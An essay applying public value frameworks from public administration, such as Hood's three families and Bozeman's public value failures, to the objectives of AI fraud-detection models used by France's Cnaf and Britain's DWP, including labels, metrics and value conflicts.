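# Using public value frameworks to evaluate objectives given to AI in public services

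## Objectives, metrics and public values

Public value frameworks classify what a government owes the people it serves, such as equal treatment, fair procedure, careful use of money, and services that keep working under strain. Scholars of public administration developed most of the current frameworks from the 1990s onwards, with human officials in mind, and have also studied how the values conflict. Public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose which tax returns to audit and which benefit claims to review, and each of these systems works towards an objective that somebody chose. Evaluating the objective with a public value framework means checking it against the values that the service owes the public, to see which it includes, which it leaves out, and which it works against.

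### One system and its objectives

A well-documented example is France's national family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), whose local offices pay family benefits, housing aid, a minimum income and a supplement for low-paid workers to 13.8 million households a month. The sums depend largely on what households declare about their income, work and family. The rules are complicated, and mistakes leave some households with too much and others with too little. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the statistical model that has helped inspectors choose files to check since January 2026. The model gives every household a risk score each month. In 2024 the previous version led to 166,000 checks, under 1% of all the offices' checks but 46% of those on site.

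The label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. Cnaf's label marks a file as positive if it contains overpayments that total at least €600 and ran for at least six months. Underpayments do not count, however large. Cnaf defends this with estimates from its random audits, which show that overpayments are more common and that 60% of them remain uncorrected after two years, against 10% of underpayments. This is a reasonable argument about where errors accumulate, but excluding underpayments is still a choice, and it means that a household underpaid by €3,000 enters the training data in the same way as one paid correctly. Households with small benefits can hardly reach the threshold, because €600 over six months is €100 a month, and Cnaf acknowledges that larger benefits mechanically raise the risk of a positive label. Cnaf has also kept the €600 figure from 2018, so inflation means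 that overpayments smaller in real terms now count.

A loss function is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Cnaf chose logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a household's characteristics into a probability. For a file with label *y* (1 or 0) and predicted probability *p*, the standard loss is

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

summed over all the files, here 12,000 that inspectors had checked at random. Nothing in the formula refers to money or hardship. In this standard form, a missed overpayment of €600 costs as much as a missed overpayment of €10,000. A high score for a family that made no mistake costs the same whether the resulting check would be a nuisance or a disaster.

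A risk score has no effect until someone decides which scores are high enough to act on. The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and Counsel's *Good decision making* describes how staff review claimants who score above a threshold. Cnaf has no fixed cut-off. Its inspectors work from a list in descending order of score, weigh other information, plan their rounds to save travel, and get as far down the list as their numbers allow, so the effective cut-off is a by-product of staffing. Cnaf expects the pre-filled income declarations it introduced nationally in 2025 to free some inspectors, and plans to move part of that capacity to checks prompted by the model. Inspectors could then reach households with lower scores without any change to the model's code.

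Inspectors also work for an organisation with targets. Under its agreement with the state, the family branch had to detect €310 million of fraud in 2019, and it found €323.7 million, according to a hearing record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. This target was for the whole branch, so it doesn't show how much was passed on to individual inspectors. But a manager who answers for a fraud total has a reason to prefer finding large overpayments to finding small underpayments, whatever the label. The later agreement, Cnaf's *COG 2023-2027*, also sets other kinds of goals, such as 91% user satisfaction by 2027 and 330,000 interviews a year to help people find benefits they could claim. It also commits Cnaf to using the same technique, data mining, with the opposite label, to find households that claim less than they could.

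Where a company builds or runs the system, the terms on which it is paid add another objective. DWP's public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, lists no third party, so the issue does not arise there. Elsewhere, a contract might pay per euro recovered, per file processed or per decision that survives an appeal, and each would reward different software even if the tender described the same service.

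A large language model generates text in response to written instructions, and those instructions set much of its objective. The French and British models are not large language models. But if an agency gave one a claimant's file, the instruction "list any income that the claimant may have failed to declare" would produce different findings from "check whether each payment was correct, in either direction". An auditor who examined only the model's training would miss the reason for the difference.

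### Purpose, objective, proxy and metric

An objective is whatever people build, train, instruct or pay a system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down as a formula. A metric is a quantity that people use to judge or steer performance. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. All of these differ from the legal purpose of the service, which is what the law requires the service to do. *COG 2023-2027* (Ministère des Solidarités, 2023) states the French purpose as ensuring that each person should receive exactly what he or she is entitled to.

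| | French benefit checks | British benefit advances |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purpose | Pay each household what the law entitles it to | Help people with their costs before the first Universal Credit payment |
| Objective of the model | Rank files by risk of a long and large overpayment | Estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent |
| Proxy | An inspector's finding stands in for the true entitlement | An official's refusal stands in for fraud |
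| Metrics | Share of checked files with an overpayment; average and median sums found | Success rate against a random control group; delay in payment |

In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) counts a referral as correct if an official then refused the advance. The official does not know whether the referral came from the model or the control group, which is a sensible guard against bias. But the refusal of an honest claimant who could not produce the right evidence would presumably also count as a success. On this measure, the model is around three times as effective as random selection. DWP has also told Parliament that the model directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years, through about 7,000 refusals, while the department's improved controls as a whole indirectly prevented much larger losses. The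 effectiveness and direct savings figures can both be right, since one compares rates and the other is a total. Neither measures how many people got help with their bills in time.

In France, the sums recovered through benefit checks may soon fall because the service has improved. Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports €508.8 million of detected fraud in 2025, almost 45% more than in 2022, on a nearly constant number of cases, which Cnaf takes as a sign of better targeting. Thomas Desmoulins, who directs Cnaf's checks, expects pre-filled declarations to reduce what checks bring in during 2026 and 2027. He welcomes this because it was one of the aims of the reform, but an evaluation based on sums recovered would record a decline. Cnaf's annual random audit of 6,000 files is closer to the legal purpose because it estimates error among all recipients,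 including those whom no inspector would otherwise visit. Metrics also tend to lose their meaning once people aim at them (Goodhart's law), but here the sums recovered could mislead even if nobody games them.

### Public value and public values

Two bodies of theory about what government is for have almost the same name. Mark Moore, of Harvard's Kennedy School, introduced one of them in *Creating Public Value* (1995), which presents public value as what public managers should produce. Moore (2018) explains in *Reflections on The Public Value Project* that the word "value" was useful because it suggested both money and a clear bottom line, and moral principles of justice and fairness. In this account, the public as a whole has to judge the worth of what government does, because government uses taxes and legal authority that belong to everyone. The satisfaction of the person dealing with an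 agency is not enough to establish that worth, especially when that person is there to meet an obligation.

Barry Bozeman's public values, in the plural, are standards. *Exploring the Public Values Universe*, by Nabatchi, quotes his 2007 definition, under which public values provide a "normative consensus" about the rights and benefits citizens should have, the obligations they owe to society, the state and one another, and the principles on which government should rest. *The Political Economy of Public Values* (Bozeman and Johnson, 2014) calls Bozeman's theory and Moore's "quite different", but they overlap. *Public Value Accounting* (Moore, 2014) describes how some of individuals' values become, through democratic process, values that the public endorses collectively and that guide the use of its assets.

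Moore's and Bozeman's ideas lead an auditor to look for different things. An auditor using Moore's idea asks whether the model makes the service worth more to the public. Cnaf's evaluation plan comes close to this, since Cnaf will compare the model's results with those of a random draw and of picking the households with the largest benefits. An auditor using Bozeman's idea checks each entitlement separately, such as whether a household that has to repay money is told why. In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, lists among the recurring violations after checks notices that gave insufficient reasons and did not comply with the regulations. An auditor could not find this problem by comparing success rates, and a better success rate would not excuse it.

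An overall judgement of worth lets a gain in one place offset a loss in another, whereas a check against entitlements does not, unless someone justifies the trade-off. The difference is not one of money against morals, since Moore counts justice as part of public value. An auditor who confuses the two may show that a system benefits the public on balance and believe that this answers the complaints of people whose rights it infringed.

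Entsminger (2022), in *Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, applies both Moore's and Bozeman's views to AI. Moore's view leads to questions about how a tool changes an organisation's mission and what the organisation can do. Bozeman's leads to questions about the obligations the tool affects, such as whether the trade in personal data behind it was acceptable. Entsminger also repeats Bozeman's warning not to confuse violating a public value with a public value failure, in which neither market nor government secures the value. An office that sends one notice without reasons has violated a value. If nobody in the system can make offices give reasons, that looks more like a failure, and retraining a model will not fix it.

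### What governments use AI for

Governments make heavy use of AI to detect fraud and error. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, published in 2026 by Georgetown University's Beeck Center, observes that a significant share of government AI looks for fraud, non-compliance and operational risk. The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. The agency that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid uses roughly 250 models to help review 4 to 5 million claims a day. The tax authority has 126 active uses, including models that select returns to audit. Meanwhile, eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion a year in federal benefits, partly because they cannot get through the paperwork.

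The Beeck Center does not quantify the share. Roughly half of recent federal uses fall in a category called mission-enabling, which covers finance, staff and buildings as well as many fraud tools, so the inventory supports the direction of the claim better than its size. The Center's counter-example is Wisconsin, where the licensing department used AI to shorten the wait for occupational licences. The number of licences in 2023 and 2024 was 35% higher than in any earlier two-year period, and the increase was worth an estimated $54 million in extra wages. Shortening the wait is a more welcoming objective than catching people out, but the number of licences is still a proxy. It does not measure whether the new nurses and contractors are competent, which is what licensing is meant to check.

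### The question

Can a list of values drawn up for human administration show that an AI objective is incomplete or wrong before harm occurs? An objective is incomplete if it leaves out something that the service owes, and wrong if achieving it damages something that the service owes. Identifying the problem before harm occurs is the hard part. The missing value is usually easy to name afterwards, as it was with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against people on benefits. Entsminger suspects that audits of public sector AI may come too late, and would rather start by asking whether the problem suits an AI solution.

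The French label gives some grounds for hope, because comparing "an overpayment of at least €600" with "no more and no less" shows, without any data on outcomes, that half of the purpose is missing. But the label alone doesn't determine what checks correct. Inspectors who open a file also correct underpayments, and Cnaf points out that these make up a quarter of the sums corrected by checks. That figure covers all checks, most of which are automatic comparisons of data. In Cnaf's results for 2025, underpayments account for 45% of the sums corrected automatically, 20% of those from checks on documents and only 12% of those from on-site checks, for which the model selects many of the cases. Other methods also select cases for on-site checks, so the label cannot fully explain the low share, but the average of a quarter is still a poor guide to what the model's own checks achieve.

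A list of values is a reliable way to evaluate the objectives given to AI only if the list is usable, there is some way to handle conflicts between its values, and there are measures that track those values.

A usable list of public values would lead two auditors reviewing the same objective to find roughly the same gaps. In *As Good as It Gets?*, Rutgers (2014) gives reasons to doubt that existing lists can do this: scholars have proposed public values ranging from justice to children's playgrounds, most classifications lack clear criteria, and the concept serves more as a heuristic than as a well-defined focus for theory or practice. Christopher Hood's three families of administrative values (frugality; fairness and honesty; and resilience) are at least short enough to apply. A heuristic may be enough to help an auditor ask better questions, but it is weak support for certifying that an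 objective omits no public value.

Any proposed alternative to the French model brings values into conflict. Two months before the launch, a working group of the fund's ethics committee discussed random selection, and the minutes (Cnaf, 2025) record that the debate would be hard to avoid. Random checks give every household the same chance of a visit. They also waste effort, since only 18% of files in the random audits met the definition in the label, and Cnaf argues that random checks would fall more often on households with no income. Cnaf considers its targeting necessary and appropriate given limited staff. The Défenseur des droits finds this justification loose, and a coalition that includes the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net (2026) has been challenging the algorithm as discriminatory before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, since October 2024. Listing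 the values on each side of this dispute does not determine how to rank them.

A public body may lack the data to measure a value even when the value is not in doubt. British equality law protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. When DWP assessed its advances model for the year to March 2025, it could compare results only by age, because too few of the claimants the model flagged had answered the optional equality questions. The model flagged people in some age groups more often, and officials agreed with it less often in those groups, so DWP decided to retrain it. DWP had the same legal duty for the other eight characteristics but no figures to check whether it was meeting that duty.

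## The main taxonomies of public values

The main taxonomies of public values were developed for different purposes, which affects how well each works as a checklist. Hood wanted to test a fashion in management, Moore wanted to advise public managers, and Bozeman wanted an alternative to market economics. Others wanted to map a literature or analyse a survey. But much of this work argues against the same ideas. Jørgensen and Rutgers describe the recent interest in public values as a "counter movement" to a narrowly managerial view of administration and to the dominance of neoclassical economics.

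### Hood's three families

By 1991, governments in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and other countries had spent over a decade making public bodies work more like businesses, with explicit targets, competition and control by results. *A Public Management for All Seasons?* (Hood, 1991) examined this movement, called New Public Management. Its advocates presented it as politically neutral because a government with other priorities would only need to change the system's settings. Critics usually objected that it sacrificed equity to efficiency. Hood thought advocates could deflect this objection too easily by offering to write equity into the targets if there was enough political pressure. A defender of an AI system can make the same offer by adding a term for fairness to its objective. Hood therefore looked for conflicts among values that nearly everyone accepts as part of good administration,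 whatever their politics, and grouped these values into three families.

| | Sigma: lean and purposeful | Theta: honest and fair | Lambda: robust and resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of success | Frugality: resources match the tasks set | Rectitude: fairness, mutuality, duties properly carried out | Resilience: reliability, adaptivity, robustness |
| Standard of failure | Waste: muddle, confusion, inefficiency | Malversation: unfairness, bias, abuse of office | Catastrophe: risk, breakdown, collapse |
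| Currency of success and failure | Money and time, for producers and consumers | Trust and entitlements: consent, legitimacy, due process | Security and survival: confidence, life and limb |
| Control emphasis | Output | Process | Input or process |
| Slack (spare capacity) | Low | Medium | High |
| Goals | Fixed and single | Incompatible ("double bind") | Emergent and multiple |
| Information | Costed and segmented, a commercial asset | Structured | Richly exchanged, a collective asset |
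| Coupling (how tightly the parts depend on one another) | Tight | Medium | Loose |

Payment by results is a typical sigma arrangement, because it avoids paying for results that nobody delivered. Theta arrangements include appeals and independent anti-corruption bodies. The "double bind" in the table is deliberate, because managers who answer to several watchdogs with different concerns find it harder to favour anyone in their decisions. Lambda arrangements include back-up systems and separate units that will not all fail for the same reason.

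The first three rows define the families. The other five have weaker support, because they are Hood's inferences about how an organisation would look if it put one family first. Hood calls the pointers for lambda tentative, and they draw on research on uncertain environments, disasters and safety culture, some of which is contradictory. An auditor can use the first three rows as criteria and the rest as leads. Low slack, for instance, is a good reason to ask who will do the work when the software is down, but it does not prove that a service is fragile.

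The families of values overlap, since dishonesty often creates waste and sometimes ends in catastrophe. Hood suspected that no single design could serve all three equally well.

### Moore's triangle and Bozeman's failures

Moore's strategic triangle sets three conditions that a public manager's plan must meet at once. As Nabatchi summarises them, the plan must be politically legitimate and sustainable, workable in practice, and substantively valuable to citizens. A data-matching model might find real errors and run well on an agency's computers, but if no law allows the agency to combine the data, the plan fails on legitimacy.

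The triangle is useful for deciding whether to start a project but less useful for finding a missing value, because it does not specify what substantive value consists of. Bozeman and Johnson note that Moore does not start with a fixed idea of what government is responsible for. Moore writes for managers who will work that out with politicians and the public, but an auditor who arrives after the contract is signed may find that this work was never done.

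In 2002 Bozeman, in *Public-Value Failure*, proposed a counterpart to the economic theory of market failure. That theory explains when markets fail to allocate goods efficiently. Bozeman accepted it for questions of price and efficiency but wanted to diagnose problems that remain when a market is efficient. There are seven criteria, and any one of them indicates a public value failure:

1. **Values articulation and aggregation.** The channels through which people express their values, and through which politics combines them, have broken down.
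2. **Imperfect monopoly.** Private providers supply something that government alone should supply.
3. **Benefit hoarding.** A group captures benefits that should reach the wider public.
4. **Scarcity of providers.** Too few organisations supply something of recognised public value.
5. **Short time horizon.** A choice looks good only because nobody has counted its later effects.
6. **Substitutability.** Policy treats a public resource as replaceable, or its loss as something money can make good, when it ought to conserve the resource.
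7. **Threat to subsistence.** Market transactions endanger basic human needs.

Bozeman's extended example is the market in human organs. Rutgers, discussing the same case, notes that a business that traffics in organs could count as a market success and still violate human rights.

Bozeman and Johnson later added two criteria, the public sphere and progressive opportunity. They define the public sphere as open communication and deliberation about public values and about collective action on them. They distinguish it from the places where the deliberation happens, so an agency with a consultation website could still fail this criterion. Progressive opportunity means social conditions that give people an equal ability to use their talents and pursue their own goals. They distinguish it from equality of results, because talents and experiences differ, but they expect that achieving it will usually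 mean redressing structural inequalities.

All nine criteria concern how a society provides for its members, so they fit a single piece of software only loosely, though some still apply well. A debt-recovery target has a short time horizon if it counts this year's receipts but ignores next year's evictions. An auditor can raise a question about articulation if claimants had no way to influence how an agency defines an error. Substitutability is less useful here, unless the agency treats later compensation as an adequate replacement for a lost home.

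### Lists from literature and surveys

Jørgensen and Bozeman (2007), in *Public Values*, set out to establish which values researchers mean when they write about public values. They reviewed and interpreted literature on public administration and political science, mostly articles in American, British and Scandinavian journals from 1990 to 2003. They recorded 72 values and sorted them into seven categories, which they called constellations, according to the part of public life that each value concerns. A textbook chapter by Anderson, in *Framework 1* (2020), summarises the result:

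| Category | Main values |
|---|---|
| Contribution to society | Common good; altruism and human dignity; sustainability; regime dignity |
| Turning interests into decisions | Majority rule; user democracy; protection of minorities |
| Administrators and political leaders | Loyalty, with accountability and responsiveness |
| Administrators and their environment | Openness or secrecy; advocacy or neutrality; competitiveness or cooperation |
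| Inside the organisation | Robustness; innovation; productivity; self-development of employees |
| Behaviour of employees | Accountability, with professionalism, honesty and integrity |
| Administrators and citizens | Legality; equity; dialogue; user orientation |

Some values, such as human dignity and integrity, have so many related values that Jørgensen and Bozeman call them nodal. They chose this word to avoid implying that such values matter more than others. Rutgers suggests that these values are central because people disagree about what they mean.

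Collecting values from many texts brings related ideas together but also removes the context that gave each word its meaning. "Responsiveness" appears in three of the seven categories in Anderson's summary. An official can be responsive to a minister, to public opinion or to the person at the counter, and these can require three different decisions.

Andersen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2012), in *Public Value Dimensions*, wanted a classification for statistical research. They started from an existing typology of modes of governance and tested their classification on survey answers from 501 Danish public managers. They distinguish seven dimensions:

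- the public at large
- rule abidance
- balancing interests
- budget keeping
- efficient supply
- professionalism
- user focus

Respondents to such surveys tend to rate every value as important, so the analysis controlled for each manager's tendency to do this. It found systematic differences between organisations at different levels and with different tasks, which Andersen and colleagues take as a sign that the classification is fruitful. Its most useful feature for an audit is that it separates budget keeping from efficient supply, because an agency can stay within its budget by doing less. However, the survey shows how managers think about values, which may differ from what the service owes the public, and a survey of claimants could have produced other dimensions.

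In *Public Values Frames in Administration and Governance* (2018), Nabatchi set out four frames: political, legal, organisational and market. Scholars had commonly divided administrative values into two groups. The "bureaucratic ethos" included efficiency, expertise, loyalty and hierarchy, while the "democratic ethos" included citizenship, social equity and the public interest. Nabatchi considered this division too general to help an official with a real conflict, and therefore split the democratic ethos into the political and legal frames and the bureaucratic ethos into the organisational and market frames. Separating the last two makes sense because entrepreneurial staff can clash with a strict chain of command.

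Each frame has its own values and way of reasoning. The political frame, for example, contains participation, representation, responsiveness, liberty and equality. These differences help explain why a lawyer and a finance director can read the same specification and each find it obviously deficient, for unrelated reasons.

### Which taxonomies could an auditor use?

An auditor needs a taxonomy that describes failure, separates values that can conflict, and can be applied in the same way by a colleague. Describing failure matters because, as Rutgers points out, people usually agree more easily on what they do not want than on what they want. The last column below is a judgement based on how each taxonomy works, not on trials with pairs of auditors.

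| Taxonomy | Describes failure? | Separates values that pull apart? | Would two auditors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood's families | Yes | Between families, but not within them | Probably on the family, less often on the precise value |
| Moore's triangle | Only as an unmet condition | No, because users supply the values | Unlikely on substantive value |
| Bozeman's criteria | Yes, in nine forms | Partly | In clear cases |
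| 2007 inventory | No | Value by value, but its categories mix them | Unlikely, because values recur across categories |
| Andersen's dimensions | No | Yes | Perhaps, with written definitions |
| Nabatchi's frames | No | Yes, between frames | Probably on the frame |

Hood's taxonomy is the best overall, but its theta family is broad. It includes both applying the same rule to every claimant and making allowance for a claimant whose circumstances the rule did not foresee. An auditor who reports that a system "satisfies theta" may have checked only one of these. The inventory is better here because it lists legality and equity separately. However, it puts robustness and innovation in one category because both concern the inside of an organisation, even though an agency that takes risks to pursue new ideas is likely to be less predictable.

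Agreement between auditors is the hardest test for a taxonomy to pass. De Graaf, in *Value-Based Governance* (2025), points out that transparency can be a procedural value, a concrete goal or a moral value, so careful readers can classify it differently. The difficulty begins before classification. Bozeman and Fukumoto (2019), in *Public Values Theory*, include an "identification problem" among the field's weaknesses. *Public values assessment as a practice* explains this problem as a lack of agreement among scholars and professionals about how to identify public values.

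Danish research shows the risk of asking each agency which values it holds. Jørgensen (2008), in *On the Study of Public Values*, reports a survey in which 80% of top public managers rated judicial values, such as legality and due process, as basic or often very important to their organisation's core work. The researchers also collected 110 statements of values that public organisations had written for themselves. These favoured responsibility, respect, development and cooperation, and seldom mentioned judicial values. Jørgensen suggests that many of the statements were about how colleagues should treat each other. That explanation is plausible, and it means that an auditor who relied on such a statement could overlook legality, which an outside list would at least include.

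### An example: "cut the average decision time"

Suppose an agency gives this objective to a system that helps process benefit claims. Governments do set aims like this. Anderson describes how British Columbia told senior hospital managers to focus on "decongestion", which meant moving patients through quickly so that fewer waited in hallways.

The objective belongs to Hood's sigma family of values, because time is one of sigma's measures of success and the goal is fixed, single and easy to check. But it covers only part of sigma. Hood counts the time and money spent by people who use a service as well as by those who run it, and the average probably omits the evenings a claimant spends looking for payslips. It also omits the time needed to correct a wrong decision, unless the agency counts the case as open until the decision is corrected.

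The theta family reveals more. Refusing every claim on arrival would bring the average close to zero, so nothing in the objective requires the agency to carry out its duties properly. The average can also hide unequal treatment. Imagine 90 simple claims that take 10 days each and 10 complicated ones that take 60. The average is

(90 × 10 + 10 × 60) / 100 = 15 days.

If the agency speeds up the simple claims to 4 days and lets the complicated ones slip to 90, the average becomes

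(90 × 4 + 10 × 90) / 100 = 12.6 days.

The agency has met its objective, and the people with the most complicated lives now wait a month longer.

For lambda, the auditor would ask how the agency uses the time saved. The objective gives the agency no reason to keep spare staff. If the agency cuts staff, the average may look excellent until a large local employer closes and claims double in a fortnight.

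The inventory leads to more specific findings. Under dialogue, the auditor would ask whether claimants can explain a discrepancy before the agency refuses them. Under protection of minorities, the auditor would consider claimants who take longer because they need an interpreter. Under self-development of employees, the auditor would consider that officials who only confirm a system's suggestions may never learn to judge difficult claims themselves, a concern that is less obvious from Hood's families.

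The inventory also supports the objective more strongly than Hood's table, which someone could easily use to treat speed as mere economy. Timeliness appears twice in Anderson's summary, once as part of a robust organisation and once as part of serving users well. A quick decision is a large part of what the service owes a claimant who has no money for the rent.

Because the inventory lists 72 values, an auditor can use it to raise a concern about almost any objective, and a minister will reasonably ask which concerns matter. It is probably better to start with Hood's families, which take minutes to apply, and then use the inventory to find the specific value at stake in each.

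### Vague, Western and unranked

Rutgers makes the most thorough case that the concept is vague. He cites a review by Van der Wal, Nabatchi and de Graaf, which found that only 87 of 397 publications on public values defined the term. Definitions also tend to be circular, explaining public values in terms of the common good and vice versa. Rutgers compares the collection of public values to the Pantheon, the Roman temple to all the gods, because people can group values together without knowing how they relate or even whether they can coexist.

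De Graaf replies that a vague concept can still be useful, since people manage well enough with words like "fish" and "love". But auditors who must certify that a computer system complies with a value need a more precise definition. They can follow Rutgers's own advice that authors who use contested concepts should state what they mean by them. "Due process" is vague in a list of 72 values, but in a particular benefits office it may mean notice of the decision, reasons, time to respond and a right of appeal. Two auditors can check for those if they agree on the definition before they begin.

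The objection that the lists are Western is largely correct. Jørgensen confirms that the inventory drew only on Anglo-Saxon and Scandinavian literature. Andersen and colleagues surveyed Danes, and Hood wrote mainly about Britain and countries with similar systems. Anderson warns that other cultures, and groups within the same society, may hold different values. Anderson reports that Canada's public sector gives openness a high priority, while South Korea's does not and puts more emphasis on robustness.

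Defenders of the lists can point to attempts to use them elsewhere. *Viešųjų vertybių inventorizacija* applied the inventory's categories to Lithuania's constitution, its main civil service laws and the ethics codes of 17 public bodies. Some of the values were similar to those in the inventory, but there were also differences. This supports the lists only weakly, because Lithuania is another European state and a researcher who sorts documents into ready-made categories is likely to find those categories in them. The bias does less damage in an audit of a British or Danish system than it would in many other countries, but even in those two countries it could hide what a minority community expects from the state.

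The taxonomies also do not rank their values. Hood does not place honesty above frugality, and Jørgensen and Bozeman discuss hierarchy among values but give no order of priority. They distinguish values that people want for their own sake from those that serve as means to others. This distinction could help an auditor ask what a faster decision is for, but it cannot settle a conflict between two values that are both ends in themselves. In *Conflicting values and conflicting rationalities*, Rutgers considers it still an open question whether people can decide rationally between values.

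Nabatchi replies that several values can be equally valid and fundamental, and that some may have no common measure. If so, a universal ranking would be a mistake. An auditor can also do much of the work without one, such as noticing that an objective based on average speed does not measure whether decisions are correct. A ranking, or some other way to choose between speed and correctness, becomes necessary when correcting that omission makes the service slower.

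## When public values conflict

If the benefits office in the example changes its objective so that officials interview claimants before refusing them, fewer refusals will be wrong, but everyone will wait longer. Most people would call this a conflict of values. That phrase covers at least four different situations, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

### Four kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict is competition for limited money or staff time. An official who spends an hour interviewing one claimant cannot spend that hour processing another's payment. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin used "incommensurable" for values that people cannot fully achieve together, but Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, treats this as incompatibility, not incommensurability. Values can compete for money even if they are measured in the same unit. If two road safety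 schemes both save lives, a ministry can fund the one that saves more lives per euro, and a bigger budget would ease the conflict.

Two values are incommensurable, in the sense that Chang recommends, if no unit measures both. For example, there is no scale on which fairness is worth 20 units more than pleasure. A bigger budget does not change this. People can often still rank incommensurable values. A manager may be certain that paying someone's rent money on time matters more than sending them a well-written letter, without knowing how many times more.

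Incomparability is a stronger condition, because it means that no ranking exists. It applies mainly to options, such as two designs for a benefits office, and always in a particular respect. The two designs might be incomparable in how justly they treat claimants but still be easy to rank by cost. Some philosophers find incomparability everywhere, even in the choice of breakfast, while most economists think it is rare or does not exist.

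Rights that cannot be traded are almost the opposite case, because they rank far above other values. If a right trumps money, no sum is large enough to justify violating it. Chang also describes thresholds, where a duty prevails until the benefits of breaking it become enormous. A claimant's right to a hearing might work like this. The cost of interviews would not justify abolishing hearings, but a flood that destroyed half the offices might justify postponing them.

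### Two out of three

Hood hypothesised that one way of organising can often serve any two of the three value families, but will struggle to serve all three equally well on any one aspect of design, and probably cannot do so on every aspect. This is because the families have different requirements. Managers find waste most easily when a unit has a single checkable goal and no spare capacity, and when they judge it by its output. Preventing abuse of office requires controls on how officials reach decisions, and outside bodies with the power to interfere. Surviving a crisis requires spare capacity, and staff who share information and admit mistakes, but judging staff by measured output gives them a reason to misreport.

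Hood's comparison of the three families of values supports only part of the hypothesis. Honesty and resilience can both rely on controlling the process, and a moderate amount of spare capacity might suit fairness together with either frugality or resilience. One design seems less likely to serve both frugality and resilience, because they need opposite amounts of spare capacity and opposite degrees of dependence between the parts of the organisation. The claim that one design can serve any two families therefore looks too strong. Hood also accepted that one design may satisfy all three in some settings, and presented the hypothesis as something for researchers to test.

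Software lowers some of the costs behind the hypothesis. Once an agency has paid for a program, recording every step of every decision costs little more, so the agency can control both process and output. Running a second copy on another server costs far less than running a second office. It is therefore easier to imagine a program that is cheap, well documented and reliable than a bureaucracy that is all three.

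But identical copies protect against only some failures. If 200 officials have to interpret an unclear rule, they will probably make different mistakes and some of their colleagues will notice, whereas 200 copies of a model that misapplies it will all make the same mistake. A second model from an independent team would help, but might cost as much as the first. Automation also tends to save money by reducing staff, and an agency needs people to hear appeals and take over in a breakdown. So the hypothesis probably does carry over, but to the whole service, including the staff around the software. An auditor who looked only at the code could conclude that it serves all three families well. This argument is based on likely costs and has not been tested.

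A developer can add a term to an AI system's objective for each of the competing watchdogs in Hood's account of fairness, but once the developer has set the weights, the watchdogs no longer influence individual decisions.

### The argument against a single score

This leads to a general objection to any objective that combines everything into one number:

1. A public service owes people several values.
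2. Some of these values have no acceptable rate of exchange.
3. A single score fixes a rate of exchange between the values it contains.
4. Therefore, a single score misstates what the service owes.

It is easy to check that a score fixes a rate. Suppose that an agency judges a fraud model by

*S* = *R* − *kE*

where *R* is the number of euros recovered and *E* is the number of households wrongly accused. If *k* is 500, the score stays the same when the agency recovers another €500 and wrongly accuses another household. In a more complicated formula, the hundredth wrongful accusation could count for more than the first, but there would still be a rate at each point. Leaving wrongful accusations out has the same effect as setting *k* to zero. Choices like this are easy to miss. The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments* describes an analysis by Finkel, of the University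 of Pennsylvania Law School, which identifies 65 value-laden decisions in policy analysis and explains how cost-benefit analysts rationalise or hide them.

Few people would deny that a public service must uphold several values. *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (de Fine Licht, 2025) describes Swedish guidance for public agencies that lists democracy, legality, objectivity, free formation of opinion, respect, and efficiency and service. A service must uphold several values even if, as a philosopher could argue, they all matter only because they contribute to one thing, such as happiness. A court that asks whether a claimant received reasons will not accept an answer about total happiness. De Graaf finds few explicit defenders in public administration of the view that only one value ultimately matters.

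The claim that some values have no acceptable rate of exchange is more controversial. Its most plausible form, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes from the philosopher David Wiggins, is that two values are incommensurable if there is "no general way" in which they trade off across all situations. An agency that applies one scoring rule to every file needs such a general rate. An official may know what to do for a claimant who faces eviction tomorrow and for one with ample savings, even though the delay worth accepting for an extra interview differs between them. A designer could make the rate depend on savings and eviction notices, but would have to foresee every circumstance that matters.

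One good reply is that every budget already implies a rate. If an agency could prevent ten wrongful debts by spending €1 million and declines, it has in effect valued preventing each one at less than €100,000. De Graaf quotes a similar point from the policy scholar Jenny Stewart, that a government trades safety for political expediency if it puts a nuclear plant where it will do the least political damage when another site would be safer. The rate exists even if nobody writes it down, and refusing to write it down can do harm. Suppose one office spends €20,000 for each wrongful debt it prevents and another spends €200,000. Moving €200,000 from the second office to the first would prevent ten wrongful debts and allow one.

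But this calculation compares wrongful debts with wrongful debts. It shows that an agency should treat the same harm consistently, not that some number of quick payments would make up for a wrongful debt. A past decision also shows only what the agency did, perhaps in a hurry or by mistake, and not whether the exchange was acceptable. Aristotle's position seems about right. Chang explains that Aristotle denied that money measures all value, but hinted that an agreed currency might be good enough for "practical purposes". An agency can use €500 for planning without believing that this is what a false accusation is worth.

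Chang's own theory raises a different problem for the single score. Compare a system that decides claims in 10 days and gives brief reasons with one that takes 15 days and interviews everyone. Suppose that neither seems better overall. If they were equal, any improvement to one would make it better than the other, so cutting the fast system's time to 9 days would make it the better system. Most people would probably not think a single day made that difference, so the two systems are not equal either. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, and some conclude from it that the options are incomparable. Chang proposes that they can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

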